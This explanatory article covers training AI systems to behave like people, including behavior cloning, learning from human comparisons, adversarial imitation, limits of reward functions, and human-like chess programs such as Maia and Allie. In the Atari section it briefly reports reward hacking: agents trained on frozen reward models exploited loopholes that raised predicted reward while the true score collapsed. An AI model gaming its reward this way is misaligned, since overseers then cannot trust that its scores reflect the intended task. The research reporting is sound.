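# Human-likeness as a training objective in games, driving and simulated characters

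## Examples and comparisons as ways of stating a target

The goal of human-likeness is for an AI system to behave as people do, including their habits and mistakes. Some chess programs play the move that a person of a given strength would probably play. Companies test self-driving software on virtual roads with simulated drivers that behave like human ones. Game studios want characters that move and fight like human players, and animators want bodies that walk like real ones. Some language models play the part of a chatbot's users so that its developers can test it without recruiting people.

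Being human-like is different from being human-level. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses "human-level" for performance that matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task, and a system can reach that while working in ways no person would. The paper also argues that human-likeness is useful in practice because people can more easily predict a partner that reasons in familiar ways, and researchers can use such systems to simulate people.

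Developers have to state a training goal in a form that an algorithm can use. When nobody can write the goal as a rule, they have mostly used two kinds of human data, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, such as a chess game, a driving log or a chat message. A comparison is a judgment about which of two behaviors is better or looks more human.

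### Learning from demonstrations

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. Behavior cloning trains a policy to give high probability to the actions that people took in the recordings. If the recordings contain N pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took there, training looks for the policy π with the lowest average loss:

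loss(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(a | s)

The loss grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. Suppose a chess position occurs 100 times in the recordings, and players moved a knight 70 times and a bishop 30 times. A policy that gives the knight 99% and the bishop 1% has an average loss of 1.39. A policy that matches the recorded proportions, 70% and 30%, has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible.

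Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Minimizing the loss amounts to estimating how often each possible course of the expert's behavior occurs. This estimate converges on the true distribution as demonstrations accumulate, even where the expert acts partly at random, provided that the policies under consideration include one that behaves exactly as the expert does.

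*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces the method's use in driving to ALVINN, a neural network from the 1980s that learned to steer from a human driver's actions. Language models are trained with the same loss to predict the next piece of a human text. The method is appealing for behavior that people can show but cannot easily describe, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

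### Compounding error, open loop and closed loop

The recordings contain only the situations that people got into. When the policy acts, its own actions affect which situations come next, and a small mistake can lead to one that no recording covers. Its next action there is closer to a guess, which can take it even further from the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error. For example, a simulated car that drifts half a meter toward the shoulder may end up in a position that no recorded driver occupied.

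In the classic estimate, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The bound is quadratic because a mistake can happen at any step and then spoil all the later ones. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, it allows 4 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.2 if errors did not compound. Errors can compound faster in continuous control, where a policy sets quantities such as joint movements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes problems in which the error over a whole run is exponentially larger than the error in the expert's own situations.

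The distinction between open loop and closed loop follows from this. In open loop, a model predicts the next step of a recording and then moves on to the next recorded step, whatever it predicted. In closed loop, the model acts and has to continue from the consequences. A single run of this kind from a starting situation is a rollout. In traffic simulation, as *Flow-ERD* (2026) sets out, the model trains on histories from real driving logs, but in use the simulator feeds it its own previous outputs. Most traffic models nonetheless train in open loop and face their evaluation in closed loop, according to *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024). (Robotics papers sometimes use "open loop" differently, for executing a batch of actions without looking again in between.)

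Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the demonstrations, retrains and repeats. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats DAgger as a standard method. Its need for an expert during training has limited its use in traffic simulation, where human drivers would have to supply corrections interactively.

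Researchers disagree about how much compounding error explains. Foster and colleagues attribute part of the squared growth with task length to the older analysis, which counted mismatched actions instead of using the log-probability loss. With that loss, and with one network for all steps, the growth becomes linear for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human populations don't act this consistently, and for experts who act partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case no algorithm avoids this, even with live access to the expert.

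In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning of one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, averaged over 51 robot manipulation tasks, and the best of five refinements reached 9.8%. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced the problem in simulation with an unlimited stream of fresh data, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Policies that chose a single action at a time almost completely failed on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. Park and Levine point to an earlier experiment in which a policy that decided at every step, using an older observation, did as well as one that committed to batches. This counts against the explanation that committing to batches helps because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Another possible explanation they give is that people's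 actions depend on earlier events that the current situation does not reveal. All of these robot results measure whether the task succeeded, not whether the movement looked human.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the scheme that much later work follows. A person watches two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better or that they are equally good. A second network, the reward model, learns to score behavior so that the scores predict the person's choices:

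P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total scores of the two clips, summed over their length. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, by trial and error, toward behavior with high total scores. This is closed-loop training because the policy learns from its own rollouts.

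People keep judging new clips as the policy improves. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys.

Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour. Anyone can see whether the robot landed upright, even though hardly anyone could produce a backflip by controlling its joints. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made this intuition explicit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving it.

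The same paper argues that demonstrations require the demonstrator to know which actions lead to a good outcome, and that a policy which follows them rarely becomes much better than the person. Microsoft Research, presenting a 2023 method for learning from rankings, notes that even endless expert recordings show only the best behavior and do not rank the rest, so a robot cannot tell which of two flawed attempts is closer to what the expert wants. In its simulated tests, recordings without the expert's precise actions were not enough to teach a robot to open a door or turn a pen between its fingers, but a handful of expert preferences made both possible.

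Comparisons also take little time and effort. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and the team found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In a user study from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants who answered preference queries rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who corrected a robot by moving it by hand rated it at 31.7. Each group had only twelve people, though the gap is large.

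The method became famous through its use in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe in which developers first train a model to imitate example answers, then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, and finally run reinforcement learning against the reward model. Imitation corrects the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on comparisons works on whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers have to restrain the optimization, commonly with a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. Lambert now counts this recipe as one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program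 can check.

### The Atari study of 2018

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of combining demonstrations with comparisons. The team trained agents on nine video games without giving them the game score. They first cloned human demonstrations, then had an annotator compare clips of about 1.7 seconds from the cloned policy. They trained a reward model on the annotator's choices and used reinforcement learning to improve the policy while collecting new comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro the agents became superhuman, which even a perfect imitator could not do.

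In most of the study's runs, the "annotator" was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. In Private Eye, comparisons badly hurt performance unless the team also generated some automatically by ranking the demonstrations above the agent's early play. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that explores at random hardly ever reaches the parts of the game worth judging. When the team froze a finished reward model and trained new agents on it, the agents in three games found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

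Success in all nine games meant a high score. The human recordings were a means of achieving one, and the best agents went beyond the recorded play.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

Success is harder to define when the aim is to resemble people. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human-like behavior as fragmented, with different individuals forming separate and often conflicting clusters. Imitating one player faithfully can therefore mean departing from another. Researchers in games, driving and simulated people also use "human-like" in three different senses.

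One target is to match how often people do each thing. If 30% of drivers yield at a certain junction, simulated drivers should yield there 30% of the time. Checking this requires many rollouts. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) therefore uses a hypothesis test to compare samples of human and artificial movement through a game. The test's results for two agents agreed with the judgments of 60 human assessors in an earlier study.

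Human-likeness can also mean passing as a person. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) places this idea in the tradition of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game and the BotPrize, a contest for computer-controlled players in the shooter Unreal Tournament. In a Turing-style test, judges say which of two behaviors came from a person. The outcome depends on the judge. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 25,650 such tests across six language and vision tasks, in which AI systems often deceived human judges, while simple AI judges were better at telling the answers apart. An agent might also pass every trial by always doing the same typical thing, and still be a poor match for how often people choose each behavior.

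The remaining sense of human-likeness is fitting in with human partners. A teammate in a cooperative game has to anticipate what the system will do, as does a driver in the next lane when the system merges. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* describes the relevant criterion, which is whether people can form an accurate picture of the system and act on it. Meeting it may not require the system to copy every human habit, and probably doesn't require it to copy every human error.

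### The claim under examination

On one view, when the goal is to behave like people, demonstrations are the target itself, and human comparisons add little. Each recording is a sample of the behavior the system should produce, whereas a reward model gives each behavior a fixed score and so cannot specify how often each should occur. Defenders of comparisons can reply that people notice unnatural behavior that a cloned policy still produces, especially after it drifts away from the recordings.

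The claim concerns where the information about the target comes from, so developers can still train on recordings in closed loop. It would be wrong in a particular case if a policy that had already learned what it could from demonstrations became measurably more human-like, in one of the three senses, after training on people's comparisons.

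## Why a score for single behaviors cannot state a mixture

Suppose a road forks, and 70 of every 100 recorded drivers go left and 30 go right. Both roads lead to the same town, and nothing in the recordings explains why a driver took one or the other. A simulated driver that matches how often people make each choice should go left in 70% of its rollouts and right in 30%.

Behavior cloning learns the mixture because its loss is lowest when the policy matches the proportions in the recorded data, as with the knight and bishop moves in the earlier chess example.

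A developer could instead give each behavior a score and use reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest average score. If the policy goes left with probability q, that average is

q · r_left + (1 − q) · r_right = r_right + q · (r_left − r_right)

which is a straight line in q. If left scores higher, even slightly, the line rises all the way to q = 1, and the best policy always goes left. If the two scores tie, the line is flat, and a policy that always goes left earns as much as one that goes left 70% of the time. No pair of scores makes 70/30 the only best policy.

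Better judges do not solve this. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, a policy that maximizes the score gives the majority's answer every time. That is harmless when the goal is to win a game or land a backflip, because one best behavior is enough.

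### How a KL penalty can keep the mixture

Developers who train on comparisons usually add a KL penalty, and the straight-line argument leaves it out. With the penalty, training maximizes

average score − b · KL(policy, reference)

Here b is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the average, over the policy's own behavior, of ln(π(a)/ref(a)), the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for a behavior divided by the reference's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows along a curve as they separate, so the best policy can lie between the extremes. At the best point, moving a little probability from right to left brings no net gain, because the rise in the score equals the rise in the penalty. Solving for the probabilities gives

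π(a) = ref(a) · exp(r(a)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let judges compare the two turns, and suppose they choose left 70% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, this corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between the scores. If the reference is uniform, meaning that it gives each road 50%, the result depends only on b:

| Penalty strength b | Policy goes left | Policy goes right |
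|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At b = 1, the comparisons return the human mixture exactly. This is the best defense of comparisons, and it is correct, though limited.

In practice, developers choose much smaller values of b, usually 0.01 to 0.1 for language models, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper shows that the best policy raises the judges' proportions to the power 1/b, which in that range means the 10th to the 100th power. If 80% of judges prefer one of two responses and b is 0.1, the policy gives that response 99.9999% of the time.

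The result also depends on the reference, which is rarely uniform. Suppose the developer has already cloned the recordings, so the reference goes left 70% of the time. If the developer then trains it at b = 1 on comparisons from judges who also split 70/30, the two sets of odds multiply and the policy ends at 84/16. The comparisons were accurate and the starting policy was right, but the policy now goes left too often because training counted the same preference twice.

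For a policy with a KL penalty to reproduce human proportions, the scores must satisfy

r(a) = b · ln(human(a)/ref(a)) + a constant

for every behavior a, where human(a) is the share of people who do it. If the reference already matches people, every behavior must score the same. If the reference is off, the scores must reflect how far off it is, behavior by behavior.

### What judges would have to report

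Whether judges' votes reproduce the 70/30 split depends on the question they are asked. If a developer asks "Which way would you go?", judges from the same population as the drivers will split about 70/30. If the question is "Which turn is more typical of human drivers?", every well-informed judge answers left, because left is more common. With unanimous votes, the score gap grows as large as training allows, and the right turn disappears from the policy. If the question is "Which of these clips shows a person?", judges may find two ordinary turns equally human. Their votes then split 50/50, the scores tie, and the policy keeps the reference policy's split.

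With a uniform reference and b = 1, comparisons recover the mixture if all of the following hold:

- Judges vote for what they would do themselves, and they resemble the people whose behavior is the target.
- With more than two behaviors, the choices still fit the reward model's formula. Opening a third road must leave the 7-to-3 odds between the first two unchanged. This fails if the new road is nearly a copy of the left one, since it will then take most of its drivers from the left.
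- The reward model learns the size of each majority as well as its direction.
- The policy can represent any mixture, and training actually reaches the best one.

When judges vote for the one of two behaviors they would choose themselves, each vote is close to a demonstration. A driving log contains the same kind of information, but it doesn't limit the driver to two options, and it records what people do rather than what they expect they would do.

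Even with suitable votes, the training objective has to preserve the proportions. Xiao and colleagues find that, assuming a fully flexible policy and perfect optimization, the extra training term that makes a policy reproduce the reward model's proportions, whatever those are, is the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) with a weight of exactly 1, apart from additions that do not affect the result. A KL penalty toward a realistic reference does not reproduce those proportions, and neither does a penalty that uses another distance measure in the same mathematical family.

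The entropy term causes a problem in language because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense that the reward model has never scored. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model this way, it produced unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty (fluent text has low perplexity). They then applied the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On two models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's proportions by 29% and 41%. This measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it is not direct evidence of how well either matches people.

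Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards entropy and one that keeps the policy near the reference. With an entropy weight of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, the cloned driver from the fork would end at about 72/28, close to the target. When they asked a model trained on comparisons in the ordinary way for short stories about a doctor, it kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Their method produced more varied stories and damaged the writing much less than the usual fix of making each word choice more random.

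But their best results came from an entropy weight between the ordinary setting and the one that restores proportions. One reason they suggest is noise. Annotators disagreed on 37% of cases in the training data, and much of that disagreement may be error, which favoring the majority would reduce. Someone who wants good answers may therefore prefer a small entropy weight, while someone who wants human proportions has to know which disagreements are mistakes and which are real differences between people.

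*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) points out that a reward for a single response assumes that people's preferences depend only on the prompt and that response, although they can also depend on the whole distribution of outputs. For example, a judge comparing driving behaviors one pair at a time sees nothing wrong with a left turn, and would have to watch many rollouts to notice that the policy never turns right.

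Comparisons are more reliable for removing behavior that nobody shows. Suppose a cloning error leaves a policy that goes left 63% of the time, right 27%, and onto the grass between the roads 10%. Judges are indifferent between the two turns but dislike the grass, so left and right both score 0 and the grass scores −5. With this policy as the reference and b = 1, the grass falls to 0.07%, and the two turns return to 70% and 30%.

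This works only if the judges are indifferent between the turns. If they favor left 55 to 45 and b is 0.1, the split between the turns moves from 70/30 to about 95/5.

### Discriminators

The condition on the scores requires the log of the human probability divided by the reference probability. A discriminator can estimate this kind of ratio from samples, so no one has to specify it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this idea in a training method often abbreviated GAIL. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data.

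*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training loop. The policy starts out random and acts in the environment. The discriminator, a second network, trains on both the policy's steps and recorded human steps, and learns to estimate the probability D that each step is human. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from D, commonly −ln(1 − D), which is high for steps that look human. The loop repeats with fresh rollouts, so the method is closed-loop, although its target still comes from demonstrations.

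With equal numbers of human and policy samples, the best possible discriminator gives a behavior the probability human/(human + policy). It follows that

ln(D/(1 − D)) = ln(human(a)/policy(a))

At the fork, this log ratio changes as the policy does:

| Policy goes left | Log ratio for left | Log ratio for right | Direction of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.34 | −0.51 | more left turns |
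| 90% | −0.25 | +1.10 | more right turns |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | none |

A fixed score would keep rewarding left turns after they had become too common. A discriminator's signal would then discourage them, because it reflects how often the policy does something compared with people. The discriminator needs human recordings throughout training to make that comparison.

For tasks with many steps, Ho and Ermon work with occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Their method minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy and the expert's, which is zero only when the two are the same. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the full objective, which also includes an entropy bonus that pulls the policy slightly away from the human proportions. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the policy at the fork would settle at about 69.6% left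 instead of 70%.

Later methods that reward a policy for passing as human include adversarial motion priors in animation and the Turing reward for language models that imitate users.

A finished discriminator cannot be reused as a score because its signal depends on the current policy. At a perfect match it gives every behavior a probability of 0.5, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing about the fork. A discriminator frozen earlier, when the policy was split 50/50, would always favor left turns. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) reports an experiment that saved discriminators at regular intervals during GAIL training and tested them on data of varying quality. Early discriminators could recognize poor behavior. The final one gave poor behavior a higher reward than good behavior, presumably because the policy no longer produced any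 poor behavior for it to learn from.

Combining the discriminator's output with a reward learned from comparisons causes problems, because comparisons have to be consistent with a fixed score and the discriminator's output for the same movement changes with every update of the policy. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) tested the combination on six simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. The comparisons came from a program that chose whichever attempt earned more of the task's true reward. The version that used the raw discriminator output as the score for comparisons performed poorly.

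To correct this, the paper adds the log of the policy's own probability to the log ratio. The policy's probability cancels, which leaves ln human(a), a score that does not depend on the policy. With this change, the method learned all six tasks. On the window task, it succeeded in 87% of attempts with nine demonstrations and no comparisons, and in 97% with one demonstration and a steady supply of comparisons. The experiment did not test whether the robots kept the proportions of behaviors in the demonstrations.

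The fork shows why that would need a separate test. Even ln human(a) is a fixed score, 0.85 higher for left than for right, so a policy that only maximized it would always go left. Adding entropy with a weight of 1 restores the mixture. If the developer then adds the judges' 70/30 preference as a second reward of equal weight, the policy moves to 84/16, as it did when the cloned policy was the reference.

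### Formal results on what rewards can express

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the point about the fork in general form. In an environment with finitely many situations and actions, any reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and does not change over time, has at least one best policy that never randomizes. Some goals can only be met by a policy that randomizes, so no such reward can specify them. The paper gives the example of spreading behavior as evenly as possible, and matching a 70/30 population is another.

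Goals of this type are convex functions of occupancy, so they are roughly bowl-shaped and their lowest point can lie in the interior. An ordinary reward is the special case in which the surface is flat and tilted, so its lowest point always lies at an edge.

Zahavy and colleagues also show how to reach these goals with a changing reward. In their game, one player sets the reward and the other trains a policy on it. After each round, the first player raises the reward for whatever has been too rare in the average behavior so far.

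Suppose the goal at the fork is to match the drivers, and the policy player goes left in the first round. Right turns are then too rare, so the second round's reward favors right. If each round's policy maximizes that round's reward, the first ten rounds go left, right, left, left, right, left, left, right, left, left. Seven of the ten policies go left, although no single policy mixes left and right.

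If both players use suitable algorithms, the average comes as close to the goal as desired. GAIL is one instance of this game, in which the discriminator supplies the rewards. The paper's title claim that reward is enough therefore holds for rewards that keep changing in response to the policy. Matching human behavior requires basing those changes on data about how often people do each thing.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found a different limit. They also assume a finite environment and a reward that ignores history, but they consider only policies that never randomize, so their theorem does not cover the 70/30 fork. They construct a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of courses of events that no such reward can express.

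Their simplest interesting example also applies to a driver who meets two successive forks and should go left at exactly one of them, no matter which. A right turn scores 0, a left turn at the first fork scores x, and a left turn at the second scores y. Both acceptable trips must have the same total score, so x = y. If x is positive, going left twice scores highest; if x is negative, going right twice does; and if x is zero, all four trips tie.

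How often this happens depends on the task. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given environment and task, or determines that none exists.

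Later work has found more goals that ordinary rewards cannot express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine tasks with several objectives, tasks where the risk of a bad outcome matters as well as the average outcome, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For each class, they work out exactly when a single reward that ignores history can express the task, and in most cases it can't.

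*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers the case of the two forks, where policies that take different actions in the two situations should rank above those that repeat the same action. Neither ordinary rewards nor rewards with an added term for the policy's action probabilities, such as the KL penalty, can produce this ranking. Reward machines can, because they keep a small memory of earlier events.

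The two forks matter for human-likeness because people are often consistent across decisions, which a single step does not show. A driver who is assertive at one junction may well be assertive at the next. Matching occupancy can also miss this consistency. If half the drivers go left then right, and the other half right then left, 50% of drivers turn left at each fork, just as if every driver tossed a coin both times. A discriminator that judges one step at a time, without a record of the first turn, cannot tell these populations apart. A discriminator that is given whole trips can, and behavior cloning can learn the difference if the policy's input includes the earlier turn.

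## Chess programs that predict human moves

Chess has unusually good data on human play. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free online chess site. The public records include each position, the move the player chose, the time left on the clock and both players' ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. The average Lichess rating was then 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000. Someone building a program to play like a 1500-rated person can train it on millions of decisions by 1500-rated people.

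Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for about twenty years, so sites that wanted a fair opponent for amateurs weakened an engine, usually by limiting how far ahead it could search. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a weakened engine also plays more like an amateur. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the program picked the move the person had played. They left out the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player), because players often know openings by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

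The first engine tested was Stockfish, the leading engine of the time. At search depths from 1 to 15, it matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest versions, which play the strongest chess, were the best predictors for players of almost all levels, including beginners.

### How Maia changed the AlphaZero recipe

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a position, gives a probability for each move, and estimates who will win. A search uses both outputs to look ahead and choose a move, and the network then trains to predict the search's choice. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero. Snapshots of Leela from different stages of its training range from weak to strong, but none of them resembled players of a particular level. One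 snapshot matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, and the best snapshot reached 46%.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but trained it on human games instead of self-play. They used behavior cloning, training the network to predict the next move a person made. They trained nine separate models on 12 million games each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They also removed the search, so Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability.

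Each of the nine Maia models predicted human moves most accurately near the rating band it had learned from, with peak accuracy of 51% to 53%. Between ratings of 1100 and 1900, every Maia model was more accurate than every version of Stockfish and Leela, and Maia was better than Leela even at predicting serious mistakes. Adding a small search of ten simulated lines lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search finds strong moves that people overlook.

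### One model for all ratings

Because Maia's nine models are independent, their predictions can vary with rating in ways that players' moves do not. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, which the Maia model for 1100-rated players solved and the model for 1700-rated players missed. The paper's own model, also called Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as additional inputs. It sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. The embeddings change which features of the position the network weighs most heavily. On the same puzzle, the probability Maia-2 assigned to the checkmate rose steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900.

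Maia-2's predictions change more smoothly with rating than those of the original nine Maia models. In 27% of 100,000 test positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original models. Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. On the main test, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia model.

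*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) describes Allie, a program that treats a game as a text in which each move is a word. Its network, a 355-million-parameter transformer of the kind used for language, was trained on 91 million games from 2022. Allie represents playing strength with two learned embeddings rather than rating categories, one for a weak player, at 500, and one for a strong player, at 3000. Ratings in between are blends of the two, with the weak embedding's share for a player rated k equal to (3000 − k)/2500, so a 1500-rated player is 60% weak and 40% strong. Blending lets the model learn from sparse data at any exact rating, but it may miss aspects of style that do not change evenly with strength.

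Maia-3 is the most accurate of these programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its network, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate in a given position, such as a rook's link to the squares along its row and column. Maia-3 also blends two rating embeddings. Its largest version has 79 million parameters, less than a quarter of Allie's.

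The programs have been compared on one set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves:

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia (the model nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

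The comparison is somewhat uneven. Maia-2 trained only on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and Tang and colleagues note that the same rating means a stronger player in blitz than in rapid. The largest Maia-3 model also had newer training data than Allie, from 2023 to 2025. Even so, a Maia-3 model with only 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, nearly matching Allie.

### Thinking time, resigning and search

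Besides moves, Allie predicts how long a person would think about a move and when a player would resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

Allie simulates more lines when it predicts that a person would think longer, with an average of 50 per move. Search improved Allie's accuracy by 0.2 points, although it had hurt Maia's. Zhang and colleagues describe the KL penalty in Allie's search as key to keeping the search close to the cloned policy.

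Adaptive search brought Allie's playing strength much closer to that of its opponents. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 online blitz games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a 2136-rated player without search and a 2528-rated player with adaptive search. Across all levels, Allie with adaptive search was on average 49 rating points from its opponents' strength, compared with 127 for Allie without search and 146 for Maia. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a model that only predicts likely human moves sometimes loses pieces in ways that they don't.

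### Game history and the ceiling for weaker players

The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few facts such as whether castling is still allowed. Maia-2 therefore leaves out the earlier moves, which makes training faster and lets it predict moves in puzzles without a move history. Tang and colleagues considered the effect of earlier moves on human choices to be small.

When Monroe and colleagues gave their 5-million-parameter model the previous seven board positions, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest improvement for weaker players. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no further gain. Earlier moves can reveal a plan that a player is still following, or a weakness that is likely to show again. The first Maia had already gained about 3 percentage points from the previous 12 plies. Later papers nevertheless describe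 it as working without history, so its 51.6% in the table may be too low if those researchers ran it that way.

Monroe and colleagues think that move prediction is approaching a limit for weak and intermediate players. They separate errors caused by randomness in people's choices, which no model given the same information can remove, from errors caused by the model's failure to capture patterns, which a better model could reduce. Weaker players' moves are easy to model but inconsistent, so accuracy appears to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to capture. Consistent with this, Maia-3's gains over earlier models without search are greatest for very strong players, at up to 5 points.

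The 50% limit is the team's conjecture, based on where accuracy stopped improving. It also depends on the model's inputs. Maia-3 receives the board positions and the two ratings, but not the time left on the clock or the player's identity. With such information, some choices that now look random could become predictable.

### What move-matching accuracy leaves out

Suppose that in some position, people of a given rating play one move 40% of the time, a second 35% and a third 25%. A program given only the position and the rating can match at most 40% of their moves on average, by always choosing the first move. A program that plays the three moves in the same proportions as people matches 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% on average, so it scores lower than the first program, even though the first never plays the other two moves, which make up 60% of human play.

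The published figures mostly avoid this penalty by scoring only the move to which a model gives the highest probability. However, this creates a different problem, because models with very different probabilities get the same score:

| Probabilities for the three moves | Accuracy of the top move | Matches if the program samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 40% | 40% | infinite |
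| 90%, 5%, 5% | 40% | 39% | 6.3 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 40% | 34.5% | 2.9 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average behavior-cloning loss, so it is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the human ones. It is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Perplexity is a better measure than accuracy for a developer who wants a model to choose moves in the same proportions as humans. Tang and colleagues report both, and found that Maia-2 had an average perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the nine Maia models.

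Both measures are open-loop, so they do not show how a program handles positions created by its own earlier moves. A good score also does not determine how a program will play, because the developer still has to choose between playing the most likely move and sampling from the probabilities. The first Maia plays its most likely move, while Allie's standard version samples.

### Why a cloned program can outplay its teachers

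A program that always plays the most common human move can be stronger than the people it learned from, because when players' mistakes are spread over many moves, a mistake is rarely the most common choice. For example, if 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes, the program always plays the right move, even though most players don't.

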